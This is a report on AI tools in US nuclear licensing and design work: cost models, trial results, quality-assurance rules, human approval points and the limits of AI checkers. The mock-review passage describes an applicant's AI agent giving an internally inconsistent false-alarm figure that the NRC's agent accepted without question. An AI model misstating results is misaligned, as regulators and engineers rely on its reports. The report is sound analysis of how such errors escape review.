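| Routine fact | 12% | 2 | 0.3% |
| Standard analysis | 24% | 12 | 3% |
| Complex engineering | 57% | 120 | 77% |
| New method | 7% | 240 | 19% |

The last column follows from the other two. Complex and new questions take up about 96 per cent of the hours, and most of that work is engineering. If the NRC asks whether our pipe still delivers 120 kg/s with a partly blocked valve, someone has to change the model, run it again and check the result before a language model can help with the reply.

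Dave and colleagues use the model to compare three ways of handling 4,000 questions:

| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional review | $89 million | 42 months |
| AI tools within each organisation | $54–73 million | 21 months |
| AI agents that exchange information through a shared protocol | $21–44 million | 15 months |

These are projections that depend on assumptions about how much work AI can do. In the second row, AI cannot reduce the time spent passing documents between organisations. For a complex question, the middle estimate assumes that this takes up 25 per cent of the hours and that AI does 40 per cent of the rest. The hours that remain are:

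120 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.40) = 84

With the shared protocol, the model assumes that AI can do 72 per cent of all the work, which leaves about 34 hours. The authors attribute the difference to the slow exchange between organisations. But if AI also did 72 per cent of the internal work without the protocol, only 55 hours would remain. More than half of the protocol's advantage on complex questions therefore comes from assuming that AI does more of the work, which the paper does not test.

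Faster drafting helps in this model, but it saves less than the headline figures suggest. The 4,000 questions account for roughly 350,000 hours of work by both sides, while NuScale spent about 2 million hours on its application. Dave compares the projected $28 million and 15 months with NuScale's $500 million and seven years, but the $28 million covers only the questions. The model also leaves out design changes during the review. NuScale redesigned valves in its emergency cooling system partway through, so both sides had to repeat a lot of work.

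The Argonne team demonstrated the protocol with a mock review of PRO-AID, the laboratory's fault-diagnosis program. One agent acted for the NRC and another for the applicant. In one exchange, the NRC's agent found that the test reports had not been independently reviewed for quality and drafted a formal request, subject to a person's approval.

In another exchange, the agents settled two rounds of questions in under two minutes, and the protocol did not require a person to approve the answers. According to the applicant's agent, the fault detector had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, used windows of 100 one-second readings and would give less than one false alarm a day. But a day contains 864 such windows, so a 1 per cent chance in each would produce about nine false alarms. The discrepancy may have an explanation, but the NRC's agent did not request one before the matter closed.

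### Guerra and Khlaaf's argument

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a US research group on AI policy, argue that generative AI is unfit for licensing work. They published before either trial reported its results. The main steps of their argument are:

1. Licensing exists to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand its hazards and control them. Preparing the documents is part of how they reach that understanding.
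2. Even a tiny mistake in the process can have catastrophic consequences.
3. Language models make such mistakes, and developers cannot eliminate them.
4. The text is convincing and people tend to trust automated output, so even expert reviewers will struggle to find subtle errors and omissions.
5. A review careful enough to find them would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

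Supporters of the tools say that people remain in charge. The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, NRC technology official Nicholas Buggs says of the agency's own use of AI that experts are "always looking at the outputs". Neither statement was a direct answer to Guerra and Khlaaf, and the department uses "validate" to mean expert review rather than comparison with measurements.

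The argument about understanding is weaker for Gordian than for the NRIC tool. Experts had already written the safety analyses that Gordian converted, so much of the thinking had presumably been done. The NRIC tool had to put together a new account of the safety case. Sinha Roy and colleagues count it in the tool's favour that the people who produced the draft were not nuclear safety specialists. Guerra and Khlaaf would see that as the problem. A specialist who edits the draft may still learn what they would have learned by writing it, but neither trial tested this.

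The claim about tiny mistakes is too broad. Plants have safety margins and several layers of protection, and most errors in a long document, such as an acronym defined twice, do not affect safety. But some small errors do matter. The wrong leakage limit differed from the right one by one added digit and one changed digit, and nothing in the sentence would have looked suspicious.

Both trials support the claim that language models make errors of this kind, but it is less clear how often. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude, without the relevant documents, answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. In the NRIC comparison, newer models with the documents got the leakage limit right. Better models will probably make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

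The trials provide less evidence on whether reviewers catch the errors. The NRIC reviewers found many, but they knew an AI tool had written the draft. Nobody planted known errors in either document, so there is no way to calculate what share the reviewers missed. The three channels in Claude's top-scoring text suggest that they missed some. The developers' reply describes a sensible procedure but doesn't show how well it works. Research on how people review AI output is better evidence on this point. The applicant remains legally responsible for the application's accuracy however it was drafted.

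The NRIC reviewers' estimate of the time saved contradicts Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction, but neither side has measurements from licensing work. Guerra and Khlaaf rely partly on a study by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools from early 2025. Those tools are out of date, and programming is different from licensing work. However, the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, which is a good reason not to rely on the NRIC reviewers' impression either.

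Companies are adopting these tools before better evidence is available. In November 2026, NuScale Power announced that it was extending Gordian to licensing, quality assurance and several other areas after a pilot that "yielded efficiency gains", but it gave no figures. NuScale could provide some of the missing measurements, because it knows how many hours its earlier application took and how many questions the NRC asked. If its next application takes fewer hours but the NRC asks more questions about errors, the tool will have shifted some of the work to the regulator.

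## What nuclear rules require of design work done with AI

An applicant for a US reactor licence is responsible for every number in its application, including any that a language model wrote. The rules on design work apply whatever tool an engineer uses, although they do not mention language models. Most of the relevant duties come from Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50), which contains 18 quality assurance criteria and dates from 1970.

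Appendix B covers all activities, including design, that affect the safety-related functions of a plant's equipment. Our cooling-water pipe removes heat after the reactor shuts down, so we can assume it is safety-related.

### What Appendix B requires

CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the text as it stood in August 2026. Several of its requirements matter for AI tools:

- The applicant may delegate quality assurance work to "contractors, agents, or consultants" but remains responsible for it. ("Agents" here means people or companies that act for the applicant, not software.)
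- The applicant must have measures to ensure that regulatory requirements and the design basis are "correctly translated into specifications, drawings, procedures, and instructions". For the pipe, the design basis includes the flow of 120 kg/s.
- People other than those who performed the original design must check that it is adequate. They may work for the same organisation, and they can review the design, use an alternative or simplified calculation, or run tests.
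- Design changes need the same degree of control as the original design. The organisation that did the original work must approve them unless the applicant names another.
- Records must provide evidence of the work that affects quality, including the results of reviews and the qualifications of the people involved.

Work that needs design control includes reactor physics, stress, thermal, hydraulic and accident analyses. These analyses cover most of the calculations that AutoSAM, MOOSEnger and the PHITS agents set up.

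The requirement on changes could cause trouble for AutoSAM, which can add design values after an engineer has approved its intermediate file.

### Complete and accurate information

Under 10 CFR 50.9, the information an applicant gives the NRC and the records the rules require it to keep must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Information is generally material if it could influence an NRC decision. An applicant that finds information with significant implications for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days.

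If an AI tool enters too large a diameter for the pipe, the calculated friction loss will be too low. The pipe may still deliver 120 kg/s if the pump has plenty of spare pressure. In that case, the statement in the safety analysis report is true, but the calculation on file is wrong. If the pump has little spare pressure, the statement may be wrong too.

The rule has no exception for errors made by software. The NRC punishes deliberate violations more severely, but an honest mistake can still break the rule.

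### Accepting commercial software

Most language models are commercial products whose developers do not follow Appendix B. Nuclear companies can use a commercial product in safety-related work through a process called commercial-grade dedication, which 10 CFR Part 21 defines. The company identifies the characteristics that matter for safety and confirms them by inspection, testing or analysis. For a pressure gauge, these might include its accuracy and its ability to survive an earthquake. The NRC has endorsed an industry guideline that adapts the process to design and analysis programs.

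Many US companies use NQA-1, a quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, to meet Appendix B. It lets a company either verify a computer program in advance for the kind of problem it will solve or verify the program's results each time.

Dedication is already common. A paper in the NRC's document library describes a shortage of suppliers with NQA-1 programmes and says nuclear companies accept products from suppliers certified to other standards, such as ISO 9001, partly through dedication.

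A language model would be much harder to dedicate than a gauge. Suppose a company wants to show that a tool miscopies fewer than one value in 1,000. If the tool made errors at exactly that rate, the chance of finding none in n values would be:

0.999ⁿ

This falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3,000. The company would therefore have to check 3,000 values, or 60 input files with 50 values each, without finding an error. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and the result would apply only to that version of the tool and to similar documents.

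Checking every input file avoids this problem but uses up some of the time the tool saves. For now it seems the more realistic choice.

### Who is the designer?

Suppose an agent writes the input file for the pipe's flow calculation. The engineer who chose the source documents and wrote the prompt also reads the file, approves it and runs the code. Has the project met the requirement for an independent check?

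Appendix B requires a check by "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", which implies that individuals or groups performed the design too. When an AI agent produces the design, the most natural candidate for the designer is the engineer who directed the agent and accepted its file. A company might argue instead that the AI was the designer and that this engineer can do the check, so the project would need only one engineer.

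NQA-1 restricts when a supervisor may verify a subordinate's design, and one of the usual conditions is that the supervisor did not set the design inputs. An engineer who selected the documents and wrote the prompt for the AI tool probably did set them. The safest reading is that this engineer is the designer and a second engineer has to verify the calculation.

No explicit rule on AI settles any of this, but the text does make the applicant responsible, whichever engineer counts as the designer.

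### Can a second AI be the independent checker?

An AI tool probably cannot verify a design by itself. Appendix B assigns verification to "individuals or groups", and NQA-1 requires them to be competent. Appendix B also requires training for personnel and records of their qualifications. The rule dates from 1970 and was obviously written with people in mind, though a company could argue that the wording leaves room for software.

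A second AI could still help check a design. Appendix B allows verification by an alternative calculation, which a second engineer could build with another AI tool. That engineer would have to judge whether the calculation was suitable and take responsibility for the conclusion.

Caution is also warranted on technical grounds because separate AI runs can make the same mistake. Two runs in the PHITS detector test agreed on a wrong answer. Even two different models could both choose the outside diameter when reading the same ambiguous drawing.

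### What to record

NQA-1 is more specific than Appendix B about calculations. A qualified person should be able to follow the analysis and check the result without asking whoever produced it. The table applies both documents to the AI-written input file.

| Item | Clear from the text | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Input file and results | Keep both | Little |
| Source of each value | Record design inputs and their sources | Whether a passage found by retrieval is enough |
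| Assumed values | Record assumptions and mark those that need confirming | Whether routine solver settings count |
| Physics code | Record its name, version and evidence that it suits the problem | Little |
| Language model and version | Not mentioned | Whether the model is a computer program used in the analysis |
| Prompt | Not mentioned | Whether it is an instruction or a design input |
| Edits | Control changes to an approved design | Whether to keep drafts from before approval |
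| Review | Record the result and the reviewer's qualifications | How much detail to keep about automatic checks |

Whether the language model's version matters depends on how the project checks the tool's output. If a second engineer compares every value with its source, the evidence for the calculation does not depend on the model. If the engineer checks only a sample because the tool did well in earlier tests, the model's version is part of the evidence.

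It makes sense to keep the version, prompt, retrieved passages and edits in both cases. They take up little storage, and Appendix B requires companies to correct problems promptly and, when a problem is significant, to find its cause and prevent a repeat. "The AI made a mistake" is too vague an explanation to help with that. With the records, an engineer might find that retrieval had returned the wrong row of a pipe table, and could then search for other calculations that used that row.

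As with CAD scripts, the prompt may not reproduce the file, so the approved input file itself has to be the permanent record.

### When the supplier updates the model

An update to the AI tool does not change a calculation that engineers have already checked and approved, because the input file and the evidence for it stay the same.

If a project verifies every file, it can use the new version for its next calculation, provided its procedures allow it. A project that relies on earlier tests has to decide whether they still apply. For a language model they probably don't, because an update that improves the average score could still make the model worse at reading pipe tables.

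Suppliers of online models can change or withdraw a version on their own schedule. If a model runs on a company's own computers, as the Gemma model in AutoDONE and MOOSEnger does, the company can keep the tested version for as long as it likes. It should also freeze the manuals, examples and stored lessons, because a change in any of these can alter the output.

Suppose instead that an update reveals that the old version often confused inside and outside diameters. Part 21 requires companies that supply safety-related components or services to evaluate defects and report those that could create a substantial safety hazard. This duty applies to a firm that sells the flow calculation as a safety-related service, but normally not to the developer of a general-purpose language model. A nuclear company that has dedicated the model takes on the duty itself, so it needs a way to learn about problems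 that the developer does not have to report.

### What the rewriting of the rules has changed

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to revise all its regulations. Final rules are due by 23 November 2026, 18 months after the order, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026, agency officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

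The duties above have changed little so far. The NRC amended Appendix B in March 2026, and the text now covers applications under Part 53, a new licensing framework. Appendix B still requires an independent check, control of changes, and records. The summary of major changes in the NRC's main reactor proposal does not mention 10 CFR 50.9.

Part 21 is less certain because the NRC's March list includes one completed rule and two planned proposals that affect it, but doesn't describe the changes. A company should read the current version of Part 21 before it dedicates an AI tool.

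The largest potential change is in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal the agency released in July 2026. It would add Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. The NRC (2026) describes Appendix T as an "internationally aligned" quality framework that would allow a more flexible supply chain.

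Appendix B does not mention software. Appendix T would require companies that use software for design analysis or design verification to document, manage and control it throughout its life, and to follow suitable software engineering standards. SAM and MOOSE would clearly fall under this requirement. An agent that writes their input files probably would too, but a company could argue that the agent only prepares text for an engineer to check.

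The reference to software for design verification does not establish whether an AI can be the checker. Engineers already use software to verify designs, and requiring controls on a tool is different from accepting it in place of a person.

Another part of the proposal, 10 CFR 50.221, concerns the credibility of models and simulations. At present, a plant owner usually needs NRC approval to replace a calculation method described in its safety analysis report, except, for example, when the new results are conservative or essentially the same. Under the proposal, an owner could make some of these changes itself if it followed a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis that the NRC had approved for that method.

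The NRC would then review how a company establishes that its models are credible, instead of reviewing every model. This could help companies adopt better codes sooner, but it would not catch a wrong pipe diameter. If the NRC reviews fewer methods individually, the company's own design verification becomes more important.

Applicants cannot rely on Appendix T until the NRC adopts a final rule. The deadline for public comments is 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

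FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that a separate rule, now final, lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. This should make it easier to use a safety analysis like the one in the Gordian trial. But the NRC says applicants must still meet all its requirements, so acceptance by either department does not excuse an error in an AI-written input file.

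### The NRC's gap study

In June 2023, the NRC began studying whether its rules were suitable for AI, and it published the results in October 2024. The study, by the Southwest Research Institute, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules. According to the NRC's summary, the institute concluded that the rules are "generally sufficient", though clarification or guidance may help in some areas.

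The study also identified 71 guides with potential gaps, or up to 14 per cent of those it examined. The two findings are compatible. For example, Appendix B plainly applies to an AI-written input file, but an engineer may still need guidance on whether to keep the prompt.

In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) groups the potential gaps into eight categories. Two of them, "special computations" and "software for critical applications", seem especially relevant to design tools. A third, "implied manual actions", suggests a problem like the one with the independent checker, where a text assumes that a person will do the work. The remaining categories include testing, monitoring, radiation safety and training. The study found that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily address the gaps.

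It made six recommendations. Four were to write guidance on:

- the quality of data for AI
- systematic testing and documentation that covers rare events
- fail-safe design and the detection of failures in safety systems
- testing and documentation for computations and predictions

The other two were to examine the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot with an AI technology that the nuclear industry is likely to use.

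An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. By September 2025 it preferred five types of document, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, writing new regulations or changing nothing. It recommended that each technical area choose its own type of document, starting with the areas where AI was already likely to affect regulated work.

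This is a practical way to begin, but other uses could get attention before design tools do. The NRC has been working with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories on a tabletop exercise to provide ways of evaluating AI. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that the exercise concerns machine learning for condition monitoring, in which software checks equipment for faults. A draft report was on the agenda in March 2026. The report may help with testing and documentation in general, but a fault detector raises different questions from an agent that writes input files.

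There appears to be no guidance yet specifically for applicants who use AI in design. The NRC's overview of its AI work, updated on 5 November 2026, lists none and describes the gap study as a foundation for future work. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) covers the agency's own use of AI, including in some licence reviews, but not what applicants should do.

Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. He recommends meeting early and sharing drafts. A company that plans to use an AI-written input file could ask at such a meeting who must check the file and which records the NRC expects to see.

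### Principles from the US, UK and Canadian regulators

In September 2024, the NRC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of non-binding principles. The regulators recommend starting from established safety and security engineering, then considering how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They also discuss human factors and how to manage an AI system throughout its life.

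These principles add the AI's degree of autonomy to the main concerns of Appendix B, which are who did the work, who checked it and what evidence exists. A tool has little autonomy if it only suggests a pipe size and an engineer recalculates it. It has much more if it writes an input file for the same pipe, runs the code and drafts the safety statement before anyone looks. The principles suggest stricter controls in the second case, but they do not specify how many values an applicant should check or whether to save the prompt.

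The UK regulator also has an older guide on validating computer codes, and Canada has an older national standard, CSA N286.7, for the quality of design and analysis programs. As in the United States, an engineer would have to work out how these apply to a language model that prepares input for calculation software.

Later international work has mostly concerned uses of AI other than design. The NRC is writing a paper with French and German organisations on how regulators can use language-processing software, and the US part focuses on reports of events at nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also has an AI working group, but Dennis's slides describe the group's parent network as focused on existing plants and those due to open within about five years. Neither effort focuses on how to check AI-written design calculations.

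### The 18-month licensing limit

Executive Order 14300 also gives the NRC at most 18 months to make a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. This limit is separate from the 18 months the agency had to rewrite its rules. The order lets the NRC pause the review period only when the applicant is at fault.

The NRC has begun to build this limit into its procedures. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a final rule on contested hearings, published on 3 November, that applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. The most complex cases, including most applications for new reactor designs, usually have an 18-month schedule. Simpler cases, such as applications to build a technology already operated elsewhere, usually have a 12-month schedule or a faster target.

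The 18-month limit shortens the review but doesn't reduce the amount of work. If each round of questions takes 60 to 90 days, six to nine consecutive rounds would fill the 18 months, even if the NRC did nothing else. In practice, the NRC would have to ask many questions at the same time.

In the Argonne cost model, 4,000 questions take the two sides about 350,000 hours. If one person works 1,800 hours a year, the number of full-time people needed is:

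| Time available | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 350,000 ÷ (3.5 × 1,800) | About 56 |
| 18 months | 350,000 ÷ (1.5 × 1,800) | About 130 |

A simpler reactor or a better application might raise far fewer questions. AI tools could also reduce the hours that the applicant and the NRC spend. But if the work does not shrink, the NRC has to assign more people, examine fewer things or miss the deadline.

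Assigning more people may be difficult. FedScoop reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people. Senators at the hearing worried about "skipped steps". The NRC says that its new rule on reusing data does not let it skip an independent review, but this does not guarantee that reviewers will have time to open every input file.

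## Where human review must remain, and whether it works

If NRC staff do not have time to open every input file, the applicant's own engineers are probably the last people who can find an error in one. The published tests give some idea of what those engineers would have to look for. The last column of the table lists errors that people found after the automatic checks had passed. (Alchemy is missing because INL has not described its checks.)

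| Tool | Takes in | Produces | Automatic checks | Where a person approves | Errors people found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurieLM | Specification | Requirements allocated to systems | Wording rules | Each requirement, rewording and allocation | 38 of 94 requirements rejected |
| AutoDONE | System requirements | Equipment list and reliability simulation | Minimum capacity and ratings; data-quality flag | Choice of design | Unsuitable pumps, altered product names, costs too low |
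| CADSmith | Description of a part | Script and solid | Script runs; solid is valid; AI judge | Nowhere | Gaps between parts of a frame |
| AutoSAM | Reports, diagrams, spreadsheets | SAM input file | Missing blocks, units, connections | Intermediate file, but with no enforced stop | Pressure too high because of a wrong form-loss value |
| MOOSEnger | Prompt | MOOSE input file | Syntax, object names, trial run | No set point | None reported |
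| PHITS agents | Description of a problem | PHITS input file | Test run; one agent also checks tallies | Nowhere | Wrong tallies, after results differed from reference values |
| ReactorFold | Target values | Fuel layout | Guide-tube positions; OpenMC simulation | Nowhere | None reported |
| Gordian | Safety analyses | Chapter of a licence application | Checking routines in the skill modules | Finished chapter | Safety limits confused with operating ranges |
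| Microsoft program | Design documents and database | Chapter of a safety analysis | Review agent | Finished chapter | Wrong leakage limit and heat output; features the design lacks |

The automatic checks mostly test whether a file follows a program's rules. People found most of the remaining errors by comparing the output with references such as a supplier's catalogue, a design document or a published physical constant. The two "none reported" entries are weak evidence of quality, because neither paper describes an engineer reviewing the outputs in detail.

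MOOSEnger itself accepts an input once the input passes the configured checks. Li and colleagues caution that a passed check supports only the claim it tests.

### Six decisions to leave with people

The errors in the table suggest six points at which a tool should stop for a named person.

1. **Accept the requirements as the tool has interpreted them.** Every later step inherits a mistake made here, and the later results will all agree with one another. The reviewer needs to see each requirement next to the sentence it came from. To find omissions, the reviewer also needs a copy of the specification that highlights the passages from which the tool took nothing.

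2. **Accept or replace each assumed value.** A value without a source is an engineering judgement, and somebody has to be able to defend it. The reviewer needs a list of all such values, including any that the software added while writing the final file, with a plausible range for each and its effect on the result. For our cooling-water pipe, doubling the assumed roughness from 0.045 to 0.09 mm raises the friction loss over 100 metres from about 16 to 18 kilopascals. That hardly matters if the pump has 50 kilopascals to spare.

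3. **Choose the design.** A ranking includes only what its formula includes. AutoDONE's formula had no term for what a pump was made to do, and ReactorFold's had none for how the fuel would behave a year later. The reviewer needs the rejected alternatives, the intended use of each product, every change from the previous design, and an easy way to reject all the options.

4. **Judge whether the analysis model fits its purpose.** A model can contain the right data and still leave out the physics that matters, or measure the wrong quantity. The reviewer needs a plain description of the boundary conditions ("the pipe rests on its supports and can rotate"), a list of what the model omits, and a comparison with measurements made under similar conditions.

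5. **Accept the result against the safety limit.** Somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable. MOOSEnger's ten problems with known answers passed if the L² error was below 0.1. In the simplest diffusion problem, the exact solution has a size of 0.5 by the same measure, so an answer almost 20 per cent too high would have passed. (The actual error was only 0.00016.) That may be acceptable in a software test but not for a fuel temperature. The reviewer needs the limit and its source, the result, its uncertainty, and the effect of the assumed values on the margin.

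6. **Sign the submission.** The applicant is responsible for the contents, so the person who signs needs the authority to delay it. That person cannot recalculate everything, but can ask for a link from each safety statement to an approved version of its calculation, the names of the people who approved it, and a list of unresolved discrepancies.

None of the tools in the table has a set approval point for the fourth or fifth decision. Their developers mostly leave both to whoever uses the result.

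### How often experts accept a wrong answer

An approval point helps only if the reviewer notices errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias (trusting the software too much) can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a diameter of 273 mm because the tool proposed it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something, such as a requirement that CurieLM left out, because the tool did not flag it.

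*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made an initial estimate, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

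The study found automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. However, the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. If a third of the advice had been wrong, for example, the rate would have been about 20 per cent. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These are simple counts from a filtered sample, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

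Randomised studies of doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. This is a reason to doubt that an AI tool's explanation of its own input file would keep a reviewer from being misled.

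AI advice can also help experts. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But the doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone, so an expert may not catch the AI's mistakes.

The effort of correcting an error can also affect whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. In AutoDONE, rejecting all three pump options takes more work than selecting one, because it means finding another pump.

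How far these results apply to nuclear engineers is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and all four studies without bias were of this kind. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.)

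Nuclear engineers would probably do better than online workers because they are experts with a strong reason to be careful. But their task may be harder than the pathologists' in one respect. A pathologist judges one number from one image, while an engineer may have to check 50 values, most of them correct, against several reports. After 20 files without an error, an engineer might naturally read the next one faster.

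### How often language models make the same mistake

Having a second language model check the first can reduce the burden on reviewers, but it works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If each question had four options and the models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree only 33 per cent of the time.

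For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model's score of 90.5 per cent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

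Neither test involved engineering. An input value can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models are unlikely to invent the same wrong diameter by chance. But the dangerous errors are often not random, because both models can misread an ambiguous drawing in the same way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer and when each model is more accurate. The first finding is a concern for CADSmith, whose coder and judge are both Claude models, although Barkley and colleagues call the judge independent. The second finding means that replacing both models with more accurate ones could reduce errors but make the judge less useful as a check.

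A nuclear company could measure this overlap on its own documents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, then counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. It compares that count with the number expected from the models' error rates and from how often other models agree on a wrong answer. To test design tools this way, the company could use questions about values in old reports that engineers have already checked.

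### What gets past two checkers

Suppose that a tool writes 1,000 input files and 10 per cent contain an error. Two checkers each miss 20 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share of files with an error that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%

If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the share is:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

Four faulty files get through in the first case and 20 in the second. One checker alone would also let 20 through, so in that case the second checker adds only cost and perhaps some false confidence.

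Most real pairs of checkers will fall somewhere in between. If m is the share of errors that each checker misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m). With m = 0.20:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Faulty files per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 7 |
| 0.77 | 16.3% | 16 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 |

The correlations in the middle rows come from the forecasting study. They describe errors in forecasts rather than errors that a checker missed, so the rows are only illustrations.

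Two checkers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 80 of the 100 errors are obvious and each checker misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 20 are subtle and each checker misses 80 per cent. Each checker still misses 20 per cent overall. But the expected number that both miss is:

80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.80² = 13

This is more than three times the 4 that the simple calculation predicts. The concern is realistic for these tools because automatic checks remove many of the obvious errors before a person sees the file.

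### Making the second check more independent

One simple remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance on AI. A piping engineer could read the inside diameter from the drawing, write down 254.5 mm, and only then open the AI-written file. Doing this for all 50 values would mean extracting them all by hand, so it is best reserved for the five or ten that affect the result most.

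*Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For an input value, the most useful explanation is probably a picture of the relevant line in the source document. For a CAD model, it might be a close-up of each joint, which Barkley and colleagues suggest as an improvement to their AI judge.

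A separate hand calculation may take less than an hour for a simple pipe. One that is accurate to within 20 per cent will reveal the wrong diameter, which lowers the friction loss by about 30 per cent, but not the 14 per cent error in the lead attenuation coefficient. Hand calculations are also less useful for a loop with many parallel channels, where the engineer has to simplify so much that a moderate difference is weak evidence of an error.

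Running a second simulation code takes more work, because somebody has to prepare another input file and explain any differences in the results. It can reveal a fault in one of the codes. But if both input files come from the same intermediate file, both will contain the 273 mm diameter and the results will agree.

A second team that starts from the original documents is a much stronger check, but for a complex model it would have to repeat the days or weeks of manual work that Abulawi and colleagues describe. The second team should not see the first team's model until it has finished its own. Otherwise, the two models might agree only because the second team copied the first. Similarly, in MOOSEnger's duct calculation, Li and colleagues let the agent read a published input file for the same problem, so the similarity between its result and the published one is weak evidence that the agent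 could have built the model alone.

The same caution applies to AI checkers. If the verification agent that Sinha Roy plans for AutoDONE uses the same language model and the same product pages as the search agents, it will probably accept some of the same unsuitable pumps. A model from another developer, with access to different sources, would be a better checker.

Giving reviewers less to check also helps. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a system for engineering analysis in which a language model reads the design procedure, inspects the data and adapts the steps, while verified engineering tools do the calculations. An engineer supervises and makes the final judgement. Reviewers can then spend less time checking arithmetic and more time checking whether the model chose the right steps and inputs. This approach requires building and maintaining the verified tools.

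### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A project can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The planted errors should resemble those that the tools make. They could include an outside diameter in place of an inside diameter, a hole missing from a plate, or a safety limit presented as an operating range. In one of the failed PHITS tasks, Ji and Boriskina traced the missing "per MeV" to a single setting, "unit = 1" instead of "unit = 2". This error would make a good test because PHITS accepts both values.

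A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. A project could reach 100 planted errors by combining results from several reviewers, which would also make the test feel less like an examination of one person.

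The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer who found 16 of the 20 planted errors also found 8 real ones, the file probably contained about 10 real errors, and 2 remain. This assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the planted errors are easier to find, the estimate of remaining errors will be too low.

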